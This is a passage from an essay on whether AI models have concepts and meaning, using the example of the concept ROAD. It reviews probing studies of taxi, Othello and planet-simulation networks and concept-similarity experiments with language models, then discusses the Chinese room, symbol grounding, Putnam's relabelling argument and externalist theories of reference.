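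Beckmann and colleagues attribute the strange map that Vafa and colleagues drew to errors in how the network tracked the taxi's position. The patterns for thousands of intersections share a small part of the network's internal state, so they overlap. When the signal for the true position is weak, noise can make the pattern for another intersection stronger than the correct one. The network may then output a move that is legal at that other intersection but not at the taxi's true position. This happened mostly on journeys unlike those in training. Training rides began 9 moves from the destination, while the pairs of places in the map test were typically 32 moves apart.

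They also reconsidered the compression test. In all 146 pairs of routes they inspected, the network had encoded the correct shared intersection at the end of both routes, including the 94 pairs that failed the test. The failures arose later, as the routes grew longer and harder.

This is good evidence that the random-walk network contained a fairly accurate map and used it. Its failures don't rule this out, since people can get lost in a city they know. But when the researchers artificially strengthened the signal for the correct position after every move, success on their version of the detour test rose only from 63.1 to 71.9 per cent, so a weak signal at that point in the network doesn't explain all the failures.

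The defence also doesn't apply to the networks trained on shortest routes. For these, the same method gave reliable readings for only 12.7 and 17.1 per cent of intersections, although the probes in the original study were right more than 90 per cent of the time. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the lower ones are shares of intersections and the higher one is a share of moments during rides. A network could have a high average over rides and still encode many rarely visited intersections badly.

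### What carries over to new problems

The inductive-bias probe that Vafa and colleagues introduced in 2025 tests how a network generalises from a small amount of new data. For Othello, the researchers randomly assign 0 or 1 to each possible board, train the network further on a few games labelled this way, and see how it labels other games. There is no single correct labelling of the boards it hasn't seen. But if the network generalises by the state of the board, it should give the same label to games that lead to the same board, and often give different labels to games that lead to different boards.

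The Othello transformer scored 0.703 for giving the same label to the same board, where 1 is perfect, while an untrained network scored 0.708. The trained network made legal moves about nine times in ten, but its training had not made it any more likely to rely on the board in a new task.

Their most striking example concerns planets. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems until it could predict the planets' positions almost perfectly. Then they trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet. By Newton's law, this force is

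F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. The researchers used a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers. Given the network's predictions for one sample of solar systems, it found that F was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)). For four other samples it found four other formulas, none of them close to Newton's.

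One reservation is that the network may have had little evidence about the masses. It learned from positions, and the path of a light planet around a heavy sun hardly depends on the planet's own mass, although the force does. The comparison model that recovered Newton's law received the masses directly. But this difference doesn't fully explain why the network also got the dependence on distance wrong, and predicting positions did not guarantee that it had learned the physics behind them.

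The Othello networks seemed to generalise partly according to which moves were legal. When the researchers trained some of them to output the whole board, the boards they produced often contained mistakes but still allowed exactly the right next moves. Beckmann and colleagues found a similar tendency in the taxi network, where intersections that offer the same moves have similar patterns. They call this affordance packing, after "affordance", psychologists' term for the actions a thing makes possible for a creature. It limits the damage when the network confuses two intersections, because a move that is legal at one is usually legal at the other.

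In one training run, the network first grouped intersections by their legal moves and only later distinguished between intersections in the same group. So grouping places by the moves they allow can be a step towards a better map, but learning can also stop there if training doesn't reward finer distinctions. A network trained only to predict how a vehicle moves next might never distinguish a runway from a straight road, since both allow the same movements.

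### Similarity between everyday objects

The taxi networks encode particular places in one city, which doesn't show whether a model groups things into kinds as people do. Psychologists have a task for studying this. In the task, described in *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019), people look at photographs of three objects and pick the one least like the other two. The third object provides a context for comparing the other two. Tomato and milk go together when the third object is a table, since both are food, but perhaps not when it is wine, since milk and wine are both drinks.

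*Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025) reports that the human data consist of 4.7 million judgements by 12,340 people about 1,854 objects. Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, collected about as many judgements from each of two models. ChatGPT-3.5 was given verbal descriptions of the objects, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 was given pictures. Even 4.7 million judgements cover only 0.44 per cent of the 1.06 billion possible sets of three objects.

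From the choices, the researchers computed 66 numbers, or dimensions, for each object that best predicted which object each system would pick. They used 66 because an earlier study of people had, so the equal number of dimensions isn't a finding. The content of the dimensions is more interesting because nobody specified it in advance. People and both models had dimensions for animals, food, technology, and transport or movement. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) lists the human dimensions, which also include "outdoors" and "long or thin". A road would presumably score highly on several of the human dimensions.

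But dimensions for white, red, black and tubular things appeared only in the human data, while the models had narrower categories, such as headwear and livestock. Models trained on text alone seem to have particular trouble with sensory features. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) also found this in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*.

Du and colleagues then tested whether the 66 numbers were enough to sort 1,112 of the objects into 18 familiar categories. The numbers from ChatGPT-3.5 put 83.4 per cent of the objects in the right category, those from Gemini 78.3 per cent, and those from people 87.1 per cent. Chance would be about 10 per cent. The models' choices therefore reflected the broad categories, although these were not part of the task.

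The same study compared the models with brain scans of people looking at photographs. For each pair of pictures, the researchers measured how similar the brain's responses were and how similar the model's numbers were. They then checked whether the pairs that were close in one were also close in the other. This method doesn't require matching individual numbers in a model to individual spots in a brain. Du and colleagues report a strong match in regions that respond selectively to certain categories. According to *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), these include the fusiform face area and the parahippocampal place area. The parahippocampal place area is more relevant to roads because it responds especially to scenes and places.

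Such a match shows that two systems arrange things in a similar order, but not that they arrive at the order in the same way. A library and a bookshop may shelve their books in much the same order, even though the library follows a classification scheme and the bookshop goes by what customers buy together.

Both models in the study date from 2022 or 2023. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) reports results for a later model, LLaMA3-70B, on the same human choices. LLaMA3-70B still fell short of roughly 68 per cent accuracy, the most one could expect given how often people disagree with one another.

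A more serious doubt is whether one task can reveal a stable set of concepts. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) compared three ways of measuring similarity: lists of features, choices among three things, and ratings of pairs. The results largely agreed for people but not for an earlier language model, whose ratings of pairs accounted for less than half the variation in its choices among three. If a person judges roads to be similar to railways in one task, we expect the same in another. It would be worth repeating the comparison with current models before relying on any one task to show how their concepts are related.

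### Typical and less typical members

In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) returned to the 1970s experiments that inspired the prototype account of concepts. They assembled 1,049 items in 34 categories, with people's ratings of how good an example each item was of its category. They compared the items and ratings with more than 40 models, from simple word lists of the 2010s to open language models of 2024 and 2025. The comparison required access to the models' internal numbers, which ruled out GPT-5 and Claude.

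A clustering program sorted each model's numerical representations of the items into groups without being given the human categories. The models' groups matched people's with an average score of about 0.55 at each model's best layer, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. Model size made little difference. BERT-large, with 340 million weights, scored 0.60, as high as or higher than models a hundred times larger.

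The match was much weaker within categories. People consider a robin a better example of a bird than a penguin. If a model encodes this, its numbers for "bird" should be closer to those for "robin" than to those for "penguin". For most of the models that generate text, the correlation between this closeness and people's ratings was below 0.15, and for BERT it was 0.38. By analogy, a model might class both a motorway and an ice road as roads without representing one as more typical.

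But distances between a model's internal numbers may be a poor guide to what it can do with a concept. Du and colleagues compared these distances with the choices two open models made in the odd-one-out task. For Qwen2-VL, which handles pictures as well as text, the choices correlated with human similarity judgments at 0.70, and the distances at only 0.42. For Llama 3.1, the two correlations were similar. So some of the weakness Shani and colleagues found may come from how they measured typicality.

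Their main claim is that language models compress information more efficiently than people do, at the cost of nuance. They score a set of categories by adding two quantities. One is complexity, the number of bits that a thing's category reveals about which thing it is:

complexity = log₂ N − (1/N) × Σ n log₂ n

Here N is the number of things, n is the size of a category, and the sum runs over all categories. If eight things fall into two groups of four, the complexity is 3 − 2 = 1 bit. The other quantity is distortion, the average squared distance between a thing's numbers and the centre of its group. A low total means the categories are simple and their members are close together. The models' clusters had lower totals than the human categories in every comparison.

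This comparison looks unfair to human categories, because the clustering program forms its groups to keep that distance small, and nobody designed human categories to do that. People group things partly by what they are for, so they put a ferry, a bicycle and a lorry together as vehicles. Shani and colleagues themselves suggest that human categories suit flexible reasoning better than compression. They also found no correlation between a model's score and its results on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions.

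### Contradictory answers about one concept

Categories inside a model might still matter little if the model can't apply them. The models that Mancoridis and colleagues tested often defined a concept correctly and then misapplied it. GPT-4o, for example, explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't fit it, and then correctly answered that they didn't rhyme. A model that makes such mistakes might be consistently following a slightly wrong rule, like a student who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables, or it might not be following any single rule.

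The researchers asked each model to produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it in a separate conversation whether the result was an example. Even a model with a consistently wrong rule would give matching answers. They scored disagreement on a scale where 0 means none and 1 is as bad as guessing. GPT-4o scored 0.64, which means its answers conflicted in about a third of cases. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.61, but DeepSeek-R1 scored only 0.04 and OpenAI's o3-mini 0.03.

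The last two models work through intermediate steps before they answer, but this does not appear to solve the problem, since both did worse on a broader test. The researchers gave each model an exam question and, if it answered correctly, had it write related questions, answer them and grade the answers. On the same kind of scale, o3-mini scored 0.66 and DeepSeek-R1 0.50, and the average over all nine models was 0.62. Mancoridis and colleagues regard these figures as a lower limit on how often the models misapply concepts. That seems too strong, since a badly worded question or a calculation error can also make a model's answers and grades inconsistent.

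The cause of the contradictions in these nine models, all from 2024 or early 2025, is also unclear. Mancoridis and colleagues attribute them to conflicting representations of the same idea. The taxi network suggests that a model may instead have one accurate representation and sometimes fail to use it. Deciding between these explanations would require studying the models' internal states.

### Why a readable pattern may not be a concept

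A linear formula can also predict an intersection's latitude and longitude almost perfectly from the taxi network's pattern for it, even for intersections that weren't used to find the formula. But Beckmann and colleagues don't claim that the network uses these coordinates. It could find its way without them, using only its compass and a record of which intersection comes after which. A similar formula worked to some extent even on an untrained network.

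They also found that the best pattern for reading information from the network isn't always the best for changing it. Linear probes could read the taxi's position with 98 per cent accuracy, but using the probes' patterns to move the taxi to another intersection worked in at most 59 per cent of scenes, compared with 93 per cent for the averaged patterns. The probes alone would have shown that the information was there, but would have given a less accurate idea of how the network stores and uses it.

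The evidence is better for the intersections themselves. The network's pattern for an intersection affects which moves it outputs and helps it do its task. When the wrong pattern is active, the network makes the sort of mistake a person would make if they believed the taxi was at the wrong intersection. These properties are close to the conditions Beckmann and Queloz set for saying that an internal state represents something. On a functional view of representation, it is reasonable to say that the network represents the intersections of Manhattan.

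It doesn't follow that the network has the concept ROAD. Its patterns represent particular intersections, and nobody has shown that it has a pattern for roads as a kind. Its only outputs are eight directions and a signal to stop, so it can't use what it has learned to determine whether a street needs repair or will be closed tomorrow. This limited use is far from being able to combine the idea of a road with any other idea.

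The studies of everyday objects do examine kinds of things, and they support the view that models can sort many things much as people do. But they rely on similarities and choices, and do not alter a model's pattern for a kind to test whether it controls what the model does next. The strongest evidence that models use what they represent therefore comes from different systems than the strongest evidence about kinds. Before concluding that one system uses the concept ROAD, researchers would want to find a pattern for roads in general, alter it, and see appropriate changes in how the system plans a route, answers a question about repairs and reacts to a barrier.

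Even that result would not settle whether a model grasps the concept, which is the third grade of possession. The taxi network, for example, was trained only on labels and moves, and whether its internal map is about Manhattan is a separate question.

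## Meaning and reference

Suppose someone invented a board game whose squares and legal moves exactly matched the intersections and streets of Manhattan. A network trained on records of the game could end up with the same weights as the taxi network. If one network's internal map is about Manhattan and the other's is about a board game, the difference can't lie in the weights. Philosophers use "reference" for the relation between a word or thought and what it picks out, and "grounding" for whatever connects the two. According to the meaning claim, a computer's internal states have no such connection to roads, however well the computer answers questions about roads.

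### The Chinese room

Searle (1980) made the best-known argument for the meaning claim in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, in response to a program from Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. For example, given a story in which a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned and storms out without paying, the program could infer that he didn't eat it, even though this isn't stated. Some AI researchers concluded that such a program literally understood the story.

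Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. The rules identify characters purely by shape and specify which ones he should pass out in response to others. Unknown to him, the people outside regard the writing as a story with questions, and what he passes out as answers. If the rules are good enough, his answers are as good as a native speaker's. He could tell someone in perfect Chinese that the road to the coast is closed without knowing that he had mentioned a road.

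The argument can be laid out in four lines:

1. If running the right program is enough for understanding Chinese, anyone who runs it understands Chinese.
2. The man in the room runs the program.
3. The man doesn't understand Chinese.
4. So running the right program isn't enough for understanding Chinese.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and it covers every program, whether a programmer wrote the rules or training produced them. Searle's reason is that symbols in a program have "only a syntax but no semantics". The rules concern the symbols' shapes, and any meaning the symbols seem to have is in the minds of programmers and users.

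Searle concluded that nothing understands solely because of the program it runs. He did not rule out thinking machines, since he regarded the brain as a machine and allowed that something with a different chemistry might also understand. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* explains, his wider target was functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by its causal role, whatever material plays that role.

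Defenders of the systems reply deny premise 1. They argue that the man is only one part of a larger system, which also includes the rules, the scratch paper and the stored symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise everything and work outdoors. The system would then be part of him, and he still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese, so Searle concluded that the system wouldn't either.

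That last step is doubtful. A house can contain a warm room without being a warm house, and showing that understanding is different would take a further argument. Searle considered the idea that the man contains two subsystems, one for each language. He argued that the English one knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that one squiggle follows another. But this describes what the man knows about the symbols, and defenders of the reply think the subsystem knows more than he does. Searle's stronger objection is that their only evidence for a second understander is the quality of the answers, when the dispute is about whether good answers are enough.

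The size of current programs makes Searle's Chinese room thought experiment harder to trust. A large language model may have more than 100 billion weights and use most of them for each piece of a word. Working by hand at one multiplication a second, the man in the room would need over 3,000 years to produce one piece. Searle could say that the principle is the same at any speed. Still, people's confidence that nothing in the room understands may come from picturing a man with a few sheets of paper.

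In the robot reply, the computer sits inside a robot with a camera, arms and legs, so that its symbols have causal connections to the things around it. Searle answered by imagining himself inside the robot in place of the computer. Some of the Chinese symbols now come from the camera and others move the legs, but he doesn't know this, and he understands no more than before. He also pointed out that anyone who makes this reply concedes that a program alone isn't enough for understanding, because the reply adds causal relations with the world.

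The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* connects the robot reply with causal theories of reference. If those theories are right, a symbol that roads regularly cause, through the robot's camera, might refer to roads even though the man who handles it doesn't know this. Searle's answer addresses whether anyone in the robot understands the symbols, not whether the symbols refer to anything.

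Someone who credits a computer with the concept ROAD must therefore deny either premise 1 or the claim that a trained computer has only a program. Denying premise 1 means holding that a running program may understand what the person or device running it does not. Someone who denies the second claim can accept Searle's conclusion, because a trained computer also has a history and causal links to the world. Bishop (2020) would accept neither option, because he holds in *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning wont fix it* that AI, as computation, "cannot understand anything at all".

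Bozşahin (2018), in *Computers Aren't Syntax All the Way Down*, argues that Searle misrepresented computers. Even the simplest abstract computer needs basic operations, such as reading a symbol or moving along a tape, which have to happen and aren't just more symbols. This correction is reasonable, but it doesn't explain how any symbol comes to be about a road. Bozşahin thinks this explanation would take a separate theory of content, tested against evidence.

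### A dictionary and an octopus

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad restated Searle's worry as the symbol grounding problem, the question of how symbols get their meaning. He compared it to learning Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. Every entry defines one string of shapes with other strings of shapes, so the learner never connects any of them to the things they stand for. Unlike Searle, Harnad thought that engineers could solve the problem. He proposed connecting a system's basic symbols to its sensory representations, including ones that capture what stays the same across different views of a kind of thing. The symbol for "road" would then depend on the features that let the system recognize roads by sight.

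Language models process vectors, which are lists of numbers, instead of dictionary entries. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) argues that the same puzzle applies to vectors. During training, words that occur in similar contexts get similar vectors, so the vectors are less arbitrary than the shapes of words in a dictionary. But each vector still seems to depend only on other words.

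In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller used a story about an octopus to argue that a system cannot learn meaning from text alone. Two English speakers live on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A brilliant octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it learns which signals tend to follow which. Then it cuts the cable and begins to answer the messages itself. Bender and Koller argued that the octopus would eventually fail to pass as an islander, for instance when asked how to build a coconut catapult, and that it could not pick out a coconut from a pile of objects.

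The prediction about catapults has not held up well. Coelho Mollo and Millière observe that language models often give plausible answers to such questions, and a superintelligent octopus should do better still. But the claim that the octopus attaches no meaning to its messages doesn't depend on the octopus making mistakes. Bender and Koller think of meaning as a relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate with them, and they think nobody could work out those intentions from the expressions alone.

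### From "joins two towns" to "road"

Text can help narrow down what a word refers to. A learner who reads that X joins town A to town B can infer that X might be a road, a railway or a river, among other things. Further sentences reduce the possibilities.

| Statement about X | What X could still be |
|---|---|
| It joins town A to town B | Road, railway, river, canal, footpath |
| People built it | Road, railway, canal, footpath |
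| It climbs over a hill without locks or lifts | Road, railway, footpath |
| Lorries drive along it on their own tyres | Road |

A single sentence about roads can fit several kinds of thing, but a language model can draw on millions of sentences, including ones that distinguish roads from runways and deer tracks. The ambiguity of a single sentence is therefore not a lasting objection to the idea that a model could learn the concept of a road from text.

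But a reader of the table can rule out the railway only because she already knows what lorries and tyres are, which the octopus does not. For a learner with only text, "lorry", "hill" and "town" are as unknown as X, and every sentence that might explain them contains more unknown words. The learner has something like a large set of equations in which every term is a variable. The equations may have very few solutions, or only one, as far as the pattern is concerned, but that leaves open whether the pattern determines what the terms stand for.

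### Swapping roads for rivers

Hilary Putnam's relabelling argument, developed around 1980, shows that which sentences are true doesn't determine what their words refer to. For example, if a road called Mill Lane joins Ashby to Barton, and a river called the Wend flows nowhere near either town, we can reinterpret the language by swapping the two. "Mill Lane" then refers to the river and "the Wend" to the road, while "road" applies to the river and "river" to the road. "Joins" applies to the river and the two towns, because the road actually joins them.

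On the swapped reading, "Mill Lane is a road that joins Ashby to Barton" is still true. So is "Roads are not rivers", since both "roads" and "rivers" have changed what they refer to. "Lorries drive along Mill Lane" is also true, because "drive along" now stands for the relation a lorry has to the river whenever it is driving along the road.

The recipe works for any one-to-one swap s. If a name originally refers to a thing x, it now refers to s(x). If a word originally applies to the things in a set F, it now applies to s(y) for every y in F. Then

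s(x) is in the new set exactly when x is in F

so every simple sentence that was true stays true and every false one stays false, and the same holds for the sentences people build out of them. Adding further sentences can't help, because the swap covers their words too. Even the sentence "'road' refers to roads" survives, with "refers" reinterpreted along with everything else.

In 1928, the mathematician Max Newman raised a related objection to Bertrand Russell's view that science tells us only about the structure of the physical world. Newman argued that if any grouping of things counts as a relation, any collection with the right number of members can have any structure. Learning that the world has a certain structure would then mean learning little more than how many things it contains.

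Both arguments depend on allowing very strange relations. If "joins" has to stand for a physical connection, the swapped reading fails, because the Wend doesn't connect Ashby to Barton. The philosopher David Lewis replied to Putnam in roughly this way. He held that some properties and relations are more natural than others and therefore better candidates for reference. This seems right, but the restriction has to come from a fact about the world rather than from the text, because a sentence such as "By 'joins' I mean a physical connection" has a swapped reading like any other.

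The relabelling argument applies equally to everything people have written, yet people can refer to roads. The argument therefore shows that something besides the pattern of sentences fixes reference, not that language models fail to refer. Sceptics and defenders disagree about whether a language model has this further thing. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that about half of the respondents to a 2022 survey of the language-processing field agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

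### Meaning as a role among other concepts

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argue that the octopus story assumes the wrong theory of meaning. They think a concept's meaning lies mostly in its conceptual role, which is how it relates to other concepts. For example, people understand "aphid-sized accordion" although none exists, and most people can reason with f = m × a even though they have little idea what force and mass ultimately are.

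The main example is the postage stamp. A stamp could be made of glass, too small to see, or larger than a house for very large parcels, and intelligent ants might use pheromones as stamps. Nobody thinks of all these cases when learning the word, but people can recognise them as stamps because they know how stamps relate to payment, letters and delivery. The same kind of knowledge lets people recognise an ice road as a road.

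Piantadosi and Hill also explain why text might be enough to learn such roles. People use their concepts when they write, so writing contains evidence of how the concepts relate, much as the moon's movements contain evidence about gravity. They mention a mathematical result from 1980 that one can sometimes recover the shape of a system with many dimensions from a recording of one of them. AlphaFold, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins, often arranges a protein correctly around a zinc ion, although its training data contained no zinc ions. They think that whether a particular language model has learned the right roles depends on how its internal states relate to one another, and that facts about its training can't settle the question.

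"Meaning without reference in large language models" (Piantadosi and Hill, 2022) argues that reference is one optional part of a concept's role, more important for some concepts than for others. The paper accepts that an octopus that learned language only from intercepted messages would lack part of the concept of a coconut, including what coconuts look like. But the word "water" meant something to people before they knew that water is H₂O.

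Relationships between concepts can determine what a new concept refers to, as Piantadosi and Hill write, if the thinker already refers to some things, as when someone who knows what letters and payments are wants to know what a stamp is. They can't do this for a system that starts with no settled references, because swapping roads and rivers leaves every relation between concepts unchanged. Coelho Mollo and Millière object that there are indefinitely many coherent networks of representations, and that something has to explain why a system ends up with one that fits our world.

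Piantadosi and Hill could answer that a concept's full role includes its connections with perception and action. They think such experience may lead to the most humanlike understanding. If the role does include those connections, though, text alone doesn't supply all of it. For a few words, such as "and" and "or", the relations are probably all there is to the meaning, but this isn't true of "road". Its role helps to explain what counts as a road, but something else has to explain why thoughts with that role are about roads.

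### Words that already have a history

Suppose ants crawling in the sand happen to trace the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and your friend Luke, who is taking a logic class, texts you the same sentence. Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, since Kurt Gödel proved this, but the ants haven't said anything. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, ask whether a language model's output is more like Luke's message or the ants' tracks.

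Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that Luke's word refers to Peano because of its history. Luke got the name from people who got it from others, in a chain that leads back to Peano himself. Luke's knowledge of Peano doesn't explain the reference. Suppose he has read only one sentence about Peano, the false one. His only substantial belief about Peano then fits Gödel, but his message is still about Peano.

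This theory, externalism about reference, goes back to Putnam and Saul Kripke in the 1970s. Putnam imagined a Twin Earth where the stuff in the rivers looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical formula, XYZ. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on both planets would have drawn the same inferences about "water", but they would have been talking about different liquids. Putnam also observed that many people can't tell an elm from a beech. When such a person points to an elm and calls it a beech, she says something false, because her word refers to whatever the experts call a beech.

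If history and deference fix reference, then the octopus argument leaves out the history of the words in the training text. Sceptics describe this text as mere form, but people have long used its words for particular things. People who built and travelled on roads used "road" for them, and no such history connects the word with the river paired with Mill Lane. A model doesn't need to know this history for its words to have it, just as Luke doesn't need to know how the name "Peano" reached him.

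Mandelkern and Linzen think that whether a language model's words refer depends on whether the model belongs to the community of speakers, a question they don't claim to settle. One possible requirement for belonging is that a speaker must intend to use words as the community does. They reject a version that requires speakers to think about reference, because small children don't do this. A weaker version requires only an implicit intention to go along with the community's use. Luke meets this requirement, unlike the ants, and language models might meet it too, but someone who believes that intentions require consciousness or goals of one's own could deny that they do.

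Mandelkern and Linzen end with a thought experiment about Izzy, who has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth. His only contact with the world is a screen of text that responds to his brainwaves. He gradually learns to use it and writes things like "Get me out of here!" Most people would presumably accept that Izzy can refer to Peano. The example shows that reference to distant things needs no sensory contact with them. But people may count Izzy as a speaker because he is a human being who wants to get out, so it is less clear what the example implies about language models.

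Even if a model's words refer to roads, the model may not have the concept ROAD. The words "road closed" on a metal sign refer to a road, and nobody thinks that the sign has the concept. Mandelkern and Linzen ask only whether the model's words refer, not whether the model itself does. Luke already had many concepts when he first met Peano's name, including those of a person and a proof, whereas a model trained on text would have to inherit nearly all of its concepts the way Luke inherited the name. Mandelkern and Linzen's argument removes one reason for denying that the output is about roads, but a sceptic can still say that the model is more like the sign than like Luke.

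### Grounding through training

Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether a model's internal representations can refer to things in the world. They distinguish five things that researchers call grounding: connecting a representation to a thing in the world, to sensory and motor representations, to other words, to what a conversation partner has in mind, or to a database of facts. They argue that only the connection to the world solves Harnad's problem. The others connect one representation to another, which doesn't explain how any of them comes to be about anything.

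Coelho Mollo and Millière argue against Harnad's solution by imagining an implant that records everything a person sees, hears and does over a lifetime. A network trained on recordings from millions of people could predict what comes next in a stream of sights, sounds and movements. Its representation of the word "road" would have rich links to grey surfaces and walking movements. But the network, like a language model, would have received only recordings. Those recordings contain far more information about the world than text does, but Coelho Mollo and Millière regard this as a difference of degree.

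Their theory sets two conditions for a state of a system to represent something. The state must carry information about that thing, possibly through a long causal chain. The system must also have kept the state, through evolution or learning, because carrying the information was useful. Smoke carries information about fire but doesn't represent it, because nothing selected the smoke to carry that information. Certain cells in the visual part of the brain respond to edges, and evolution kept them because they do. The second condition explains how a representation can be wrong, since a cell kept for responding to edges misrepresents what is there when it fires without one.

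Language models can meet the first condition because people who have dealt with the world wrote the text the models learn from. Most people know about enriched uranium only through others who have dealt with it, and their thoughts are still about uranium. For the second condition, Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on the further training that chatbots receive. Human workers rank a model's answers by standards that usually include truthfulness. A second network learns to predict the rankings, and engineers then train the model to give answers that this network scores highly. Suppose an internal state carries information about which mountain roads close in winter. If training strengthens that state because it leads to true answers, the state has the function of tracking those roads.

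In a 2026 summary of the final paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière add, more tentatively, that predicting text may be enough in narrow domains such as board games, where keeping track of the board helps predict the next move. They discuss newer robot models, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training connects images and bodily states with successful action. On their theory, a camera alone would not be enough, because a network that receives pixels might represent only patterns of pixels. They also take seriously the possibility that a model's states represent features of the world that don't match any human concept.

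It is hard to tell, though, what training has selected a state for. Suppose every document reports that a coast road is open, but a landslide closed it last night, and the model says the road is open. Its internal state is wrong if it is about the road, but accurate if it is about what people write about the road. Training favours states about the road only where the people who rank the answers know more than the documents contain. Often they don't, and they may also reward answers that merely look accurate. This doesn't refute the theory, but it means that the existence of such training doesn't show which states are about roads.

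Other critics think the theory makes representation too easy. One reader of the 2026 summary remarked that engineers also adjust the internal states of a simple controller, such as one that keeps a machine at a steady speed, until those states guide successful behaviour. Cojocariu rejects the whole approach in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?* (2026). He considers grounding an achievement of living organisms that encounter the world and care about what happens to them, and he thinks language depends on this contact and can't create it.

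Coelho Mollo and Millière explicitly leave open whether language models understand anything. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what successful reference is then supposed to achieve. Arguably, it would meet one of the sceptic's conditions, since a thinker must have states that are about roads to grasp the concept of a road, even if grasping it also requires more.

### Thinking without senses

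Some critics of language models argue that the models don't think, because genuine thought requires senses and they have none. In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, Chalmers (2024) rejects the claim that thought requires senses. He asks the reader to imagine a "pure thinker", a being that thinks but has never been able to sense anything or form images. The eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna described a similar case, a man floating in the air who can't see or feel even his own limbs but is still aware that he exists. Chalmers begins with a pure thinker that does only arithmetic. If such a being could judge that one plus one is two, then thought doesn't always require senses.

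Chalmers then looks for theories that would rule out a pure thinker. Some philosophers and psychologists hold that concepts depend on sensory experience, on relations to the environment, or on the body. Chalmers distinguishes a weak version of each theory, which applies to some concepts, from a strong version, which applies to all of them. The weak versions are plausible, since RED probably depends on experience and WATER on some connection with water. But only the strong versions would rule out a pure thinker, and he finds little evidence that TWO depends on experience, the environment, or the body.

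A pure thinker could also have concepts such as CAUSE, LAW and OBJECT, and could form hypotheses about the structure of an outside world. It couldn't fully possess RED, and perhaps not WALKING or the ordinary concept of space. If it can also exchange text with others, it can think about many more things, including Barack Obama, the way people think about someone they have only read about. Such a being would partly possess ROAD. It could know that roads connect towns and that lorries use them, but it might have only an abstract idea of how far apart the towns are and what it is to walk between them.

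This picture fits a theory on which some of a concept's content comes from experience and the more abstract kind comes from the concept's role in thought. The theory has some of the same problems as other appeals to conceptual roles. By Newman's argument, a pure thinker that supposes only that some quantities stand in certain relations has supposed almost nothing. Chalmers can reply that the thinker supposes causal relations, which not just any grouping of things will satisfy. He would then have to explain how the thinker's concept CAUSE comes to be about causation, and he says in the paper that he isn't offering a full theory of content.

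Critics may also distrust Chalmers's method, which treats what seems conceivable as possible unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise. Before modern chemistry, people could have imagined water without hydrogen, which is impossible. Chalmers acknowledges that thought might likewise turn out to have a hidden nature that involves the senses, but he sees no good candidate for it. He also stipulates that his pure thinkers are conscious, so someone who believes that thought requires consciousness can accept everything he says about them and still deny that language models think. He claims only to have answered the argument from missing senses, and he seems to have shown that its general premise needs much better support than it usually gets.

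### Similar structure from text and from pictures

Several experiments suggest that models of text and models of images organise things in somewhat similar ways, which would be unexpected if text contained little information about the world beyond language. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe a study by Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick, who gave GPT-3, a language model from 2020, a few colour words with the three numbers that produce each colour on a screen. The model could then estimate the numbers well for other colour words. It also learned directions such as "left" and "north" in a small grid made of text characters, and still handled them when the researchers rotated the grid.

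In 2023 Jiaang Li and colleagues compared 12 models trained only on text with 14 trained only on images. The researchers learned a linear mapping, which uses only weighted sums, from one kind of model's internal space to the other's. The match improved as the models got larger.

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, that different models are converging on a shared representation of reality because the same world lies behind all their data. To test it, they took captioned pictures and checked whether a caption's nearest neighbours in a language model matched its picture's nearest neighbours in an image model. Better language models agreed more with image models, but the highest scores were only about 0.16, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The convergence is therefore only partial, as one would expect given that text-only models have trouble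 with sensory features.

Some researchers have even matched two systems without any paired examples. Piantadosi and Hill cite work from 2017 that translated words between languages without a dictionary, by aligning the overall arrangement of one vocabulary with that of the other. In 2025 Rishi Jha and colleagues translated one text model's embeddings (the vectors in which it encodes whole texts) into another's, without having any text that both models had encoded.

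These results weaken one part of the octopus argument. If the octopus could see, it could learn to group objects by sight as well as learn English from the cable. If those groupings were similar enough to the relations it had learned between words, a few labelled objects might let it work out which things were coconuts. The results also support Piantadosi and Hill's view that text contains much of the structure of human concepts, and the view that people's dealings with the world leave usable information in what they write.

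The matching methods don't overturn the relabelling argument. They work because researchers allow only restricted mappings, such as linear ones, while Putnam's argument allows any swap. Two models that agree perfectly could also both be about the wrong things. If someone reinterpreted the states for roads as states for rivers in both models, their agreement would stay the same. Any reason to prefer the ordinary interpretation has to come from how the data arose. Light from actual roads reached the cameras, and people who had travelled on actual roads wrote the sentences.

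## Whether computation depends on an interpreter

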